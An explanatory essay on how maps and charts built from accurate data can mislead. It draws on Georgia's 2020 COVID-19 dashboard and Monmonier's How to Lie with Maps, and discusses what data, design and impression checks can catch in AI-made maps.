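# Misleading maps drawn from accurate data, and how to check maps and charts made by AI

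## How a correct map can leave a false impression

A misleading graphic is a map or chart that leads readers to believe something false. Some contain wrong numbers, but many plot accurate numbers and mislead through the order of the bars, the shading of the areas, the places left out or the wording of the title. Cartographers and statisticians have collected examples for decades. AI systems now make maps and charts on request, often for people who will never look at the underlying data, so someone has to decide what to check before these graphics are published.

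### Georgia's bar chart

In late April 2020 the US state of Georgia began to lift its COVID-19 restrictions. Residents consulted the state health department's web page daily to judge whether they could reopen a business or send a child to daycare. Early in May the page carried a bar chart of new confirmed cases, over the previous two weeks, in the five counties with the most infections. The bars got shorter from left to right, day after day. In fact there was no clear downward trend: cases had held steady or dropped slightly, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Where does Sunday take place twice a week?*

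The fault lay in the horizontal axis, where the dates ran from left to right in order of most cases to fewest, not in calendar order. A blog post, *Because of this terrible chart in Georgia, people could die*, lists the sequence, which began with 28 April, 27 April, 29 April, 1 May and 30 April, and later put 7 May just before 26 April. The order of the five counties also changed from one date to the next, according to Business Insider's *A 'cuckoo' graph with no sense of time or place*, so a reader could not follow a county across the chart by its position.

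A Twitter user pointed out the dates on Saturday 9 May. The department replaced the chart two days later, and the governor's office apologised. People explained the false decline differently, but none of them attributed it to wrong case counts. A department spokeswoman blamed an error in sorting the dates, an aide to the governor blamed a software vendor, and the governor's communications director wrote that the graph "was supposed to be helpful". Emails obtained by Atlanta magazine for *Behind Georgia’s Covid-19 dashboard disaster* show that SAS, a data-analysis company, had built the page under contract to the governor's budget office, with little input from the health department, whose name was on it. One state legislator found it hard to see how the chart could have been an accident, while another saw no intention to mislead.

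### Three levels of check

A *data check* tests whether the plotted values match their source and were calculated correctly. For the Georgia chart, a checker would compare each bar with the figure in the state's records for that county and date. The chart would very probably have passed, because the check doesn't cover the order of the bars.

A *design check* tests whether a graphic breaks any rule on a list of known *misleaders*, features that tend to produce a false reading of correct data. One such rule is to put dates in calendar order. A program can apply it without any knowledge of the epidemic by testing whether each date on the axis is later than the one before, so a design check would have caught the misordered dates in the Georgia chart. Programmers call software that applies written rules in this way a linter. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites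 the Georgia chart as a real case and includes "inappropriate order" in its list of 21 misleaders.

An *impression check* compares what readers believe after seeing a graphic with what the evidence supports. For this chart, a tester would ask a group of readers whether cases in the five counties are rising, falling or flat, then compare their answers with the trend in the records. Readers who did not check the date labels would have answered "falling", so this check would probably have caught the problem as well. But it requires readers, time, a well-chosen question and an agreed right answer, which is a lot of work to detect unsorted dates.

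Other charts on the same page are better examples of how accurate data can leave a false impression. The state had begun to date each case to the day the patient's symptoms started. Reports took up to several weeks to arrive, so the counts for the most recent days were always too low. Even with its dates in order, a chart would turn downwards at the right-hand end while the epidemic grew. Before the page went live, the health department's epidemiologists had pointed out that the daily case graph lacked shading to mark the last 14 days as pending. After the launch, residents complained that the graphs seemed designed to show a decline. SAS's team lead for Georgia replied that "a clear asterisk under the chart" explained the missing cases. But the charts left some viewers believing that cases and deaths were falling dramatically, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Georgia revamps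 virus maps, charts that critics said were confusing* (2020).

Such a chart passes a data check, since its figures match the file as it stands that day. Whether it passes a design check is less clear. Chen and colleagues' list includes "concealed uncertainty", which might cover the case, but whoever applies the rule has to know that the last 14 days are incomplete. That depends on how Georgia collects its reports and can't be seen in the column of counts. Asking readers would at least have shown whether the asterisk worked. The complaints and press reports show that some people were misled, or feared that others would be, but not how many.

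### The choices inside a map

Anyone who turns a table into a map makes a series of decisions, and each can give a false impression even when the figures are correct.

The mapmaker first decides what to show and what to leave out, which cartographers call *selection*. Days before Georgia's page launched, the state's lead epidemiologists noticed that the draft list of "top five" counties omitted Dougherty County, which includes Albany, then the US city with the second-highest number of cases per head. Such a list can rank counties correctly by its chosen measure and still omit the place a reader most needs to know about.

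An *areal unit* is an area for which a map reports a figure, such as a county, a postcode district or a state. Units differ enormously in size, and readers give large ones more weight than their populations justify. Foster (2019), in *Statistical Mapping (Enumeration, Normalization, Classification)*, illustrates this with a well-known county map of the 2016 US presidential election. The blue counties together held over 31 million more people than the red ones, but most of the map is Republican red, so at a glance the Republican candidate seems to have won far more votes. The map coloured a county of a thousand voters as deeply as a county of a million. Mapmakers can reduce some of these distortions by *normalising* the data, for example by dividing the number of cases in each county by its population, though a large and nearly empty county is still filled with one shade.

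The earth is round and the map is flat, so the mapmaker needs a *projection*, a rule that converts positions on the globe into positions on the page. Battersby (2017), in *Map Projections*, gives one of the simplest:

x = R(λ − λ₀), y = Rφ

Here λ is a place's longitude and φ its latitude (both as angles), λ₀ is the longitude at the centre of the map, and R is the radius of the globe. The rule treats degrees as distances on a flat grid. Lines of longitude draw together towards the poles on the globe but stay the same distance apart on this map, so a country at 60 degrees north looks twice as wide, for its height, as it should. Every projection has some fault like this, because none can keep both areas in proportion and local angles correct. The Mercator projection, for example, keeps local angles but distorts areas. Battersby concludes that no projection is best, only better or worse for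 a given purpose. Mapmakers have little choice of projection for many online maps, because the ready-made background comes in a variant of Mercator, which enlarges land far from the equator.

*Generalisation* is the removal or alteration of detail to keep a map legible at its size. The mapmaker drops small features, straightens wriggling lines, merges neighbouring buildings into one block, and sometimes moves features. Raposo (2017), in *Scale and Generalization*, gives the example of a city on a river bank. Once the mapmaker has smoothed the river, its line may run through the city or away from it. The mapmaker must then move the city slightly out of place to keep it on the correct shore, which matters more than its exact position. A map can therefore be accurate without showing every point exactly where it is on the ground.

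*Symbolisation* is the choice of colours, sizes, shapes and classes to represent data. White (2017) explains in *Symbolization and the Visual Variables* that people generally read darker shades as higher values, and different shapes as different kinds of thing, without any ranking. A *choropleth map* shades each area according to its value, relying on readers to take darker as higher. Most choropleth maps use only a handful of shades, so the mapmaker has to set *class breaks*, the cut-off values that decide which areas share a shade. Suppose the values run from 10 to 50 per cent and there are four classes. Equal intervals put the breaks at 20, 30 and 40 per cent, while quantiles place them so that each class holds a quarter of the areas. Both methods are standard, but switching between them can change a county's shade even though its value stays the same.

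Georgia's health page also had a choropleth map of total cases per 100,000 residents in each county, coloured from blue to red. In July 2020 a Twitter user put the maps of 2 July and 17 July side by side. WSB-TV (2020) reported that cases across the state had risen by 49 per cent in between, yet the two maps looked almost the same. Each had only three red counties. The maps looked alike because the class breaks had moved. The journalist Walker Bragman followed the legend from day to day and found that the lowest class ended at 620 cases per 100,000 on 2 July, at 715 by 7 July and at 949 by 17 July. A county with 800 cases per 100,000 would have been above the lowest class on 2 July but in it on 17 July.

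The department's spokeswoman, Nancy Nydam, said in its defence that the maps showed differences between counties and not increases over time, that people should not compare one day's map with another's, and that with fixed breaks "the entire map would end up one color". She was partly right, because breaks that move with the data do help readers see which county is worst today. But they also hide whether things are worse than a fortnight ago, which people who consult a page every day are likely to want to know. Under the changes announced in the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Improvements Coming to COVID-19 Daily Status Report* (2020), the department kept the scale fixed for four weeks at a time, published the old maps whenever the scale changed, and added a map of cases from the latest two weeks only.

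The last group of decisions is *framing*, which covers how much territory or time the graphic shows, and its title, captions and comparisons. Georgia's chart of cases over time marked the dates of the governor's orders. Its label for 27 April, "shelter in place extended for at risk", was true, but Bragman pointed out that the state had also let restaurant dining rooms and cinemas reopen that day. A reader looking for a link between reopening and the later rise in cases would not have found it there.

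### Two ways AI makes a map

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can make a map by writing code. The user supplies a table and a request in ordinary words, and the model writes a program that reads the table, matches each row to a county boundary, sorts the values into classes and draws the map. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026) presents a system of AI agents for mapping hazards. It is part of a growing body of work in which language models interpret a request, reason about the design and generate code. Some of these systems use separate agents to plan the work, write the program and debug it.

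A map made this way is easier to check because anyone with the program and the table can run the program again and trace a dark county back to its row. The program may still divide by the wrong population column or use figures the model typed in itself, but a data check can find the line of code where that happens.

The other way AI can make a map is to draw it as a picture. To train a common type of image generator, called a diffusion model, developers add noise to images step by step until nothing recognisable is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then turn noise into a new image that fits a written prompt. When the prompt asks for a map, the result looks like one, but the model has not consulted a data table or boundary file. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Envisioning generative artificial intelligence in cartography*, warn that such maps may contain nonexistent rivers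 and mountains, made-up place names and distorted distances.

A forecast map can show places that don't exist even if the forecast is sound. In January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho that gave "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and indicated that "Whata Bod" would miss the stronger gusts. Neither town exists, as Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’*, and other places on the map were also wrong. According to the agency's statement, in beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*, a local office had used AI to create the base map, the background for the forecast.

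Some systems combine the two approaches. Kang and Wang describe one, CartoAgent, in which the AI model designs the colours and symbols but leaves the geographic data unchanged. A checker may not be able to tell from a finished image how it was made, so they also need to ask for the program and the table.

Maps that are accurate but misleading are mainly a problem when AI writes code to draw them. A map that AI draws directly from a prompt tends to fail the earlier data check, or there is no data to check it against, so there is little point in asking whether its class breaks are fair. A map drawn by code can have every value right and still mislead through its selection of data, projection, class breaks or title. The model may have chosen these, or left them to the plotting software's default settings, without the user noticing that there was a choice. A program with no bugs would still repeat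 the fault of Georgia's July map if it recalculated its class breaks from the latest figures each time it ran.

The best-known catalogue of the ways maps mislead is *How to Lie with Maps* by the American geographer Mark Monmonier, first published in 1991 and now in its third edition (2018). Monmonier drew up his list with human mapmakers in mind, and anyone who checks maps and charts made by AI has to decide whether to use it. They also have to decide whether somebody still needs to find out what readers come away believing once a graphic has passed both a data check and a design check.

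## What Monmonier's How to Lie with Maps lists

Monmonier (1991), in *How to Lie with Maps*, starts from the fact that every map distorts. A map is flat and far smaller than the land, and at the map's scale its symbols are nearly always wider than the things they stand for. On a map where one inch stands for 100,000 inches of ground, a road drawn as a line a fiftieth of an inch wide covers a strip 167 feet across, though the real road may need only 40. The mapmaker has to move or leave out the pavements, houses and side streets that the line would cover. Monmonier calls such distortions "white lies" and argues that a map without them would be useless.

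Most readers tolerate white lies in maps, with good reason. The Washington Metro map shows the wrong distances between stations because the designer enlarged the crowded centre and compressed the suburbs. Passengers want to know which line to take, in which direction, and where to change, and a map with true distances would show this less clearly.

Monmonier says the same tolerance lets mapmakers get away with serious lies. Readers accept that a mapmaker has to move some things and drop others, and they assume the mapmaker knew where to stop. One who leaves out something awkward therefore gets the same trust as one who leaves out a side street. Monmonier thinks people are easier to fool with maps than with words, because schools teach pupils to read the small print but teach them little about maps and diagrams. This is his opinion as a geography professor, after what he calls "an academic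 lifetime of browbeating undergraduates", and he doesn't support it with a study of readers.

The book's other main claim, which Monmonier stresses, is that any map is one of an indefinitely large number that someone could make of the same place or from the same data. He shows three maps of land use around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which a computer program drew from a single detailed database. The program's instructions for simplifying the data favoured towns on one map, farmland on another and forest on the third. All three are legitimate simplifications of the same records, but someone who saw only one would not know that the others were possible.

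### From road maps to propaganda

The book starts with scale, projection and symbols, because every map has them. A stated scale such as 1:50,000 becomes wrong when a newspaper shrinks the map to fit a column, but a scale bar stays correct because it shrinks with the map. Monmonier warns twice against shading areas by a total, such as the number of inhabitants. Readers take a dark shade to mean a high concentration, so a large county with scattered residents looks as crowded as a small one with the same number of people. Circles of different sizes are better for showing totals, while shading suits rates.

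The chapter on generalisation names the ways mapmakers drop, smooth and move features. It also includes enhancement, which means adding invented detail to a line, such as typical meander loops in a river, to make it look natural. Points and areas need further operations, so a mapmaker may use one dot for twenty tornadoes or replace the dots with a shaded belt. Mapmakers also classify similar features so that they can share a symbol.

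Standard map symbols can mislead even when nobody means any harm. Near Rochester, New York, several commercial road maps marked the junction of two highways with the usual diamonds for an interchange. But builders had started and not finished some of the connecting lanes, so drivers from the east who wanted to turn north had to continue to the next exit and double back.

Monmonier also lists blunders, which he says are by definition not lies. In the early 1960s the American Automobile Association left Seattle off its road map of the United States. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, US troops had only some obsolete British maps and a tourist map, and an air attack destroyed a mental hospital that the maps didn't mark. Checking the data against a better source would find many errors like these. Problems with dates are less obvious. A "new" street map may be four years out of date in one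 district and ten in another, and a map of income per head may divide one year's income by another year's population.

The chapter on advertising uses mainly invented examples. A railway company's map straightens its winding route and thins its rival's line. It also omits the name of West Skelter, the station where the line really ends, three miles from the business district. An airline's map connects each city to a hub with a line that suggests nonstop flights, though all but one of the planes from Burlington, Vermont, stop in Buffalo on the way.

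Most of the political examples are real. In February 1940 a Nazi magazine for American readers printed a chart comparing Germany's 264,300 square miles with the British Empire's 13.3 million, and asked whether Germany could be the aggressor. A reader could check the areas and still be misled, because a country's size doesn't show whether it has attacked its neighbours.

Military mapmakers have even falsified positions. From the late 1930s, under the control of the security police, Soviet cartographers deliberately misplaced towns, rivers and railways on maps for public sale. The mapped position of the town of Salmi moved 14 kilometres between atlases of 1962 and 1969. Monmonier discusses omission in the same chapter, with Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, as his main example. The official map of 1946 showed the canal but not its use as a chemical dump since 1942. By the time of the 1980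 map, developers had filled in the canal and built homes there, residents had fallen ill, and the state had relocated 239 families, but the map showed none of this. Monmonier calls such gaps "silences", a term he borrows from the map historian J. B. Harley.

Monmonier recommends his chapters on data maps and colour above the others to users of mapping software. The pattern on a data map depends on the class breaks, the areal units and the index. The title also affects the impression the map gives; for example, "Job Losses" sounds worse than "Labor Force Participation". He warns against using different hues to show different amounts. He expects that ten people asked to arrange cards in seven hues from low to high would produce ten different sequences, whereas most people can easily put five or six greys in order. This is a thought experiment, and he reports no results from real readers.

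The University of Chicago Press, on its page for *How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition*, calls the 2018 version "fully updated for the digital age", but Levine, in *Review of How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition*, notes that the older chapters often gained only a paragraph or two on digital mapping. Monmonier moved the chapter on colour nearer the front and replaced a short chapter on multimedia with three new ones on satellite and aerial images, maps that mark what is forbidden, and animated, interactive and mobile maps. The reviewer for The Map Room's *How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition* (2018) considered the lack of material on maps that go viral on social media a blind spot.

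In 1991 Monmonier warned that personal computers let map users lie to themselves without knowing it. The 2018 introduction to *How to Lie with Maps* warns that anyone with software and an internet connection can "easily lie to themselves and others", a change of wording that bears on AI.

### Eleven rules for developers

The part of the book most like a checklist is in the chapter on development maps, where Monmonier gives eleven rules for a property developer who wants a town planning board to approve a project. The advice is ironic, and he wants readers to recognise the tricks. He says they work best on a local board and worst in state or federal court.

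The first technique on the list is selective omission. The developer leaves out anything that might suggest litter, congestion or noise, such as rubbish containers, lorries and loitering teenagers. Monmonier adds that the whole plan should be clean and simple enough for the gaps to look natural. This simplification is a white lie that hides a serious one, because readers are unlikely to notice missing rubbish containers on a plan that leaves out all small objects.

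The next technique is strategic cropping, in which the developer keeps an adjoining park in the frame but crops out anything ugly next to the site. A plan for a landfill would leave out the school or the homes on its boundary. Everything inside the frame can be accurate, but a board member who doesn't know the neighbourhood has no reason to suspect that there is a school.

The developer can also distract the board with extra material. People tend to assume that a detailed map is an accurate one, so Monmonier's advice is to "dazzle with detail". Fire hydrants and mailboxes can camouflage an embarrassing feature, and aerial photographs and historical maps keep people busy looking for their own houses. Each hydrant may be exactly where the map puts it, so checking the features one by one would find nothing wrong.

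Several other rules are about emphasis. The developer should choose favourable data and themes, play down anything unfavourable that has to stay on the map, and stamp mature trees on the plan, although the real ones will be saplings. If all else fails, the developer can promise jobs and tax revenue. The developer should also have an excuse ready, such as a computer error, a technician's mistake or an earlier draft included by accident. Officials in Georgia blamed a sorting error and a software vendor for their misordered dates. That may be true, but a dishonest official could give the same explanation, so it doesn't show whether the misordering was deliberate.

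The remaining rule, "generalize creatively", is hard to detect in use because the result looks like ordinary generalisation. Soil maps usually omit any patch that a pencil head would hide, though on a map at 1:20,000 such a patch could hold several large building plots. A developer who drops a patch of unsuitable soil from a map can cite that convention. A checker would need the original soil survey, and perhaps new soil samples, to find out what happened.

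Governments can leave out whole towns in the same way. Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Cartographic Techniques* includes a map from a 1978 tourist guide to South Africa, which the apartheid government published. The map shows white cities but leaves out black settlements, even where the black townships had more people. Mapmakers often drop smaller towns to save space, so a tourist could wrongly conclude that there were no large towns in the gaps. Even if every town on the map had the right name and position, a checker would need a separate list of settlements and their populations to see that larger ones were missing.

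### One map under several headings

Monmonier's chapters cover different kinds of topic, so they don't provide a rule for placing each misleading map under a single heading. Projection and colour are parts of a map, generalisation is a step in making one, blunders are a cause of misleading maps, and propaganda and advertising are purposes. The 2018 edition is a little tidier. Its introduction says that chapters 2 to 5 give principles for all maps and that the later chapters treat specific types, though blunders are still grouped with the principles.

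A single map can therefore belong in several chapters. Lecturers for the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group, often spoke beside a massive Mercator map of the world that showed China and the Soviet Union in red. The projection exaggerated the size of the Soviet Union, the colour suggested danger, and the purpose was propaganda. Monmonier also invents an advertisement for a company that sells software for drawing electoral districts. In his example, 26 of the 50 states use something else, but the advertisement's map shades the states that use the product. Many of these are large western states, so the company seems to have won well over half the country. The map misleads because states differ in size, a subject that belongs to the chapter on data maps.

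The overlap does little harm to someone reading the book to become more sceptical. It causes more trouble for anyone counting misleading maps by type, because two careful people could classify the same map differently and report different totals.

Separating white lies from serious ones is just as hard. One possible test is whether the map needs the distortion to stay legible. The Rochester road maps would pass, since a small map needs standard symbols, yet they gave drivers a false idea of the junction. Another test is intention, but sources disagree about how to apply it. In the textbook chapter *Lying with Maps*, Deluca and Nelson count unintentionally misleading mistakes as white lies, whereas Monmonier does not consider a blunder a lie. Yet his chapter on blunders includes a section on deliberate ones, such as the false streets that publishers add to catch competitors who copy their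 maps.

A map made for a good cause can also mislead. Monmonier shows homeowners how to argue for a lower property tax with a map of carefully chosen neighbours' houses, and recommends a title that reinforces the point, "as an able propagandist" would. He compares maps to guns and lacrosse sticks, which can be good or bad depending on who holds them and why.

Government mapmakers have agreed on a limit for one kind of distortion, error in position. The US National Map Accuracy Standards require that on maps at scales of 1:20,000 or smaller, 90 per cent of the points tested lie within a fiftieth of an inch of their correct position, which is 40 feet on the ground at 1:24,000. Checkers test only well-defined points, and the guidelines encourage them to ignore features that the mapmaker may have moved to avoid an overlap. The standard is workable because anyone can measure a position, but a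 map that leaves out a township could still meet it.

### Which entries a program could apply

A linter can test for an entry on Monmonier's list only if it has the necessary information. Some tests need little more than the map's specification and data, while others need facts from outside the map.

| Entry in the book | What a program could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Shading for totals | Flag a choropleth map that shows a count instead of a rate | A label for each column of data |
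| Many hues for amounts | Test whether the colours run steadily from light to dark | The colour scheme |
| Distorted areas | Flag a projection that doesn't keep areas in proportion | The projection, and whether readers will compare areas |
| Default class breaks | Redraw the map with other breaks and count the areas that change shade | The data table |
| Mismatched dates | Compare the years of the two figures in a rate | A date for each column |
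| Selective omission | List what the map leaves out | An independent list of features, and a view of which ones matter |
| Strategic cropping | List what lies just outside the frame | The same, plus the decision the map is meant to inform |
| Distracting detail | Count the features and labels | A judgement of which ones are relevant |

Even the easier rules need exceptions. For a map of gains and losses, Monmonier approves of colours that run from blue through grey to red. A program that required a steady progression from light to dark would reject them.

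A program's ability to detect omissions depends on the list it checks the map against. It could test the South African map by flagging any missing settlement with more people than the smallest one shown, provided its list included the townships, but a list from the same government might leave them out as well. A program would have needed a list of chemical dumps to find the fault in the Love Canal map, and somebody would have had to think of compiling one. Detail is harder still to judge, because a hydrant is clutter at a hearing about a shopping centre but useful at a hearing about fire safety.

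### Distortion by default

Although deceit provides many of the book's best stories, Monmonier is more concerned with the bias that too often comes from mapmakers who are too lazy or incurious to try another version. His prime example is the choropleth map. Mapping software commonly divided the data automatically into, say, five equal intervals, because beginners were more likely to buy a program that gave them a map at once. Users could choose other class breaks from a menu, but too many accepted the first map as the standard answer, a result Monmonier calls "bias by default".

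In *Lying with Maps*, a later article in a statistics journal, Monmonier (2005) treats lying with maps as a special case of lying with statistics, and holds that ill-conceived maps, as well as deliberately contrived ones, can greatly distort geographic reality. The claim in *How to Lie with Maps* that carelessness often matters more than deceit is plausible, since accepting a default takes no effort. But Monmonier doesn't count misleading maps by cause, and such a count would be hard to make because a careless map and a deliberately misleading one can look identical.

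If he is right, his warning applies to AI as well. A language model that writes a mapping program may also rely on defaults, or use whichever method is most common in the code it learned from. Someone who asks for a map in one sentence may get only a finished picture, without the menu that a user could open in 1991.

The chapters on motive give little help in finding faults of this kind, because nobody had a motive. The chapters on the parts of a map still apply, since poor class breaks hide the same differences whoever or whatever set them. Because defaults are predictable, a checker can look them up in the software's documentation and know which settings to question. A developer can still deceive readers deliberately by asking the model to crop out the school.

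### The objection to the word "lie"

Some critics reject the idea behind the book's title. Harley (1989) argued that historians should stop assuming that mapmakers produce objective, scientific knowledge, and should start from the premise that "cartography is seldom what cartographers say it is". Denis Wood and John Fels had already examined North Carolina's state highway map as a text with cultural and political meanings. On this view, every mapmaker argues for something by choosing what to include. Calling some maps lies implies that a map could be neutral, which these critics consider impossible. The word may also make readers less careful if they watch for propaganda but accept official maps as fact.

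*A Letter from the Guest Editors* recalls that Harley and Monmonier both wrote about ethics in a 1991 issue of the journal *Cartographic Perspectives*. Harley considered the idea that an accurate map must tell white lies to be special pleading. He complained that cartographers blamed "blunders" and "distortions" on outsiders while treating their own conventions as natural. He also discussed small-scale maps of South Africa on which many black townships were invisible. He answered the suggestion that this was more negligence than deceit by saying that the maps supported the powerful against the disenfranchised.

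The two men also disagreed about Arno Peters, a German historian who promoted a world map in the early 1970s that kept areas in proportion. Peters presented it as a fairer picture of poor countries than the Mercator. Monmonier mocks the campaign, pointing out that equal-area projections had existed since at least 1772 and that many distort shapes much less than the one Peters chose. Harley thought the real issue was power, because Peters wanted to help nations he felt maps had slighted, and cartographers were defending their authority to say what a true map is.

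Monmonier's book already partly answers the critics. He calls maps "authored" collections of information, accepts that two different views can both be valid, and uses Harley's own idea of silences in his account of Love Canal. He can say that a map misleads without having a neutral map to compare it with, as long as he has a question that readers bring to the map and some evidence about the answer. Suppose a planning board wants to know who lives or studies near a proposed landfill, and the developer's map suggests that nobody does, although there is a school next door. The map has misled the board, even if every other possible map of the site would also favour somebody.

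This reply is weaker when nobody has thought to ask the question. Monmonier suggests that readers might see several maps instead of one, or experiment with the data themselves. Harley objected that information often reaches the cartographer already "pre-censored". If an AI system drew a hundred different maps of South Africa from one table of towns that omitted the black townships, they would be missing from every map.

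## One table drawn as several accurate maps

Maps drawn from the same complete table can contradict one another. Monmonier demonstrates this with an invented region of 28 square towns, giving the average number of televisions per household in each. The table below places each average where its town lies on the map.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 8.90 |
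| Second row | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 2.60 | 4.20 |
| Third row | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Bottom row | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ownership is lowest along the bottom, at one set for every five households, and rises to a peak in the top right-hand corner.

### Equal intervals and quartiles

Shading these towns in four classes requires three class breaks. Mapping programs commonly offer equal intervals and quartiles (quantiles for four classes) as ways to set them. The values range from 0.2 to 8.9, so each equal interval is (8.9 − 0.2) ÷ 4 = 2.175 wide. Quartiles should put seven towns in each class, but two towns tie at 1.90 and have to go in the same class.

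| Shade | Equal intervals | Towns | Quartiles | Towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.2 to 2.3 | 23 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Light | 2.4 to 4.5 | 4 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 7 |
| Dark | 4.6 to 6.7 | 0 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 6 |
| Darkest | 6.8 to 8.9 | 1 | 1.9 to 8.9 | 8 |

The equal-interval map is pale almost everywhere, with one very dark town in the corner. The quartile map has eight towns in the darkest shade, and the shades get darker in rough bands from bottom to top. A town with 1.9 televisions per household is in the lightest class on the first map and the darkest on the second, and 20 of the 28 towns change shade between the maps. Every town's shade matches its figure in the legend, so both maps would pass a data check.

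Neither map is very good. With equal intervals, one class is empty and another groups towns whose rates differ tenfold. With quartiles, the darkest class runs from 1.9 to 8.9, while a break separates a town at 1.3 from one at 1.4. A program given the table and the class breaks could find all these faults by counting the towns in each class and measuring the spread of their values. But it would flag both maps, and it couldn't determine which one an editor should print, because that depends on what readers want to know. Monmonier accepts that quartiles are useful to someone looking for the towns in the top quarter. The only consistent advantage he sees in equal intervals is that they are easy to calculate.

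The choice of classing method also changes maps of real data. *Exploropleth* (Narechania, Endert and Andris, 2025) presents a web tool that draws the same data with 16 classing methods side by side. One example compares eight methods, each with six classes, using life expectancy in US counties. Scott County, Kansas, where life expectancy is 80.85 years, fell into the second-lowest class under one method, the highest under another, and the fourth or fifth under the other six. Oglala Lakota County, South Dakota, which has the lowest life expectancy in the country, at 62.44 years, was among the counties whose class changed least. A checker could run the same comparison on any choropleth map and list the areas whose shade depends heavily on the method. An editor with that list would know not to build a headline on Scott County, though the list wouldn't show that the published map was wrong.

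### Breaks chosen to suit an argument

A mapmaker can also set the breaks by hand to get a particular picture. Monmonier warned in a 2005 article that classing can either reveal a meaningful trend or promote a misleading reading. Suppose a campaigner shades the 28 towns in only two classes. With the break at 2.5 televisions per household, 23 towns are pale and the region seems short of televisions. Moving the break to 0.5 makes 21 towns dark, and the region seems to have plenty.

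A program could detect that most of a map was in its palest or darkest shades. To determine whether that was misleading, it would need a standard from outside the table, such as the national average or the region's rates in earlier years, because the 28 ownership rates alone don't show whether ownership is high or low.

Some clients ask for this kind of map. Narechania and colleagues interviewed 16 cartographers and mapping specialists, one of whom recalled a client complaining that a draft didn't highlight three districts. The client wanted the breaks changed so that the three would be bright red and people would "think there is the problem". The *Exploropleth* tool makes such a request easy to meet. In its "paint mode", a user clicks on an area to force it into a chosen class, and the software moves the breaks to fit. In the developers' illustration, a user puts one county in North Carolina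 and one in Georgia into the lowest class, and most of the counties in the United States turn the same dark blue. The screen shows a warning to use the feature only for education.

Some of the best breaks are set by hand, however, so banning hand-set breaks would be a mistake. For a map of states, Monmonier recommends a break at the national average, identified in the legend, so that a governor can see whether the state is above or below it. A program can detect breaks that match no standard method and prompt for a reason, but a person has to judge whether the reason is good.

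### Making two maps agree or disagree

People often put two maps side by side to see whether two things are related. Monmonier adds a second figure for each of his 28 towns, the average number of children per household, which is also lowest along the bottom of the map and highest in the top right-hand corner. With five classes for televisions and a matching five for children, every town is in the same class on both maps. He then changes only the class breaks on the children map. Although the data are the same, only a handful of towns are now in the same class on both maps, and the relationship seems weak.

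The same trick can make a weak relationship look strong, especially if the mapmaker makes the darkest areas coincide. Monmonier believes that inexperienced readers judge how alike two maps are largely by their darkest areas. He thinks some even see two maps as alike when they have similar amounts of the darkest shade in different places.

A program can catch this device more easily than breaks that make rates look high or low, because it can check the maps against the data. Given both columns of figures and both sets of breaks, it can calculate the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when there is little or no linear relationship. It can then compare the coefficient with the share of areas that have the same shade on both maps. If the two disagree badly, the breaks misrepresent the relationship. Monmonier also recommends drawing a scatterplot, with one dot for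 each area, because a single coefficient can miss a curved relationship and a few extreme values can distort it.

Another advantage of a scatterplot is that every town gets a dot of the same size. Monmonier redraws his two mismatched maps with the same figures and breaks, but gives the towns very different areas. The maps now look alike because the largest towns are in the same class on both, and only small towns change class between them. He admits the example is contrived but insists "it is not atypical", since census tracts and electoral districts with similar populations often differ widely in area.

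### Where the boundaries run

Shading large areas can also make bad news look good. In another of Monmonier's invented regions, unemployment falls in three of the five areas, which cover much of the map, and rises in the other two. A politician in power would shade each area by the change in its unemployment rate, so that the favourable shade dominates. An opponent would use symbols to show the number of extra people looking for work, which draws attention to the cities.

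The table behind these maps shows that the number of unemployed people fell by 25,000 in the three improving areas and rose by 220,000 in the other two. The favourable map hides this. Only one worker in six lived in the improving areas. A program that had the labour force of each area could work this out and warn that the shade covering most of the map applied to a small minority of the people. With only the rates, it would find no error, because the rates are correct.

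County boundaries also affect the pattern. The 28 towns have 11,200 households and 12,150 televisions between them. Suppose the two left-hand columns of towns form one county, the three middle columns another and the two right-hand columns a third. The counties then have 0.74, 1.04 and 1.60 televisions per household, and ownership seems to rise gently from left to right. If the counties followed the rows instead, with the two middle rows joined, the rates from top to bottom would be 3.09, 1.32 and 0.20. Ownership would then seem to fall from top to bottom, and the highest county rate would be more than fifteen times the lowest, instead of about twice.

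Very different town data can also produce the same county map. Monmonier gives an alternative table for the region in which the bottom row has the highest ownership, at two televisions per household, instead of the lowest. When the towns are grouped into the left-to-right counties, this table gives the same rates of 0.74, 1.04 and 1.60. Someone who saw only the county map could not tell whether the towns along the bottom had two sets per household or one set for every five households.

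Monmonier makes a similar point with a real case. In 1854 the London physician John Snow knew where each cholera death had occurred, so he could plot the deaths as dots, and they clustered around a water pump in Broad Street. Monmonier groups the same deaths into areas in three different ways to show how shaded maps might have diluted the cluster.

A program can test for this only if it has figures for smaller areas than the map shows, which it can regroup to see whether the pattern remains. Often nobody outside the statistics office has such figures, because census bureaus combine their data to protect people's privacy. A checker can then only make sure that the caption names the areal unit. Monmonier suggests wording such as "at the county-unit level", which reminds readers that a map by town might look different. He also warns against drawing conclusions about individual homes, since a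 village average of two televisions per household might come from a few collectors and many households with none.

### Counts, rates and rates of change

The mapmaker also decides which number to map. If the mapmaker shades the 28 towns by total televisions, in four equal intervals, the two darkest towns have 1,085 and 1,260 sets. The town with the highest rate, 8.9 televisions per household, has only 890 sets and falls into the class below, so readers who took dark to mean heavy ownership would pick the wrong town. One of the two darkest towns averages just 1.55 sets per household, but it has 700 households, seven times as many as the town with the highest rate.

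*GeoLinter* (2023) describes a program that flags choropleth maps whose data have not been normalised. To draw a better map, software must also divide by the right number, which here is the number of households.

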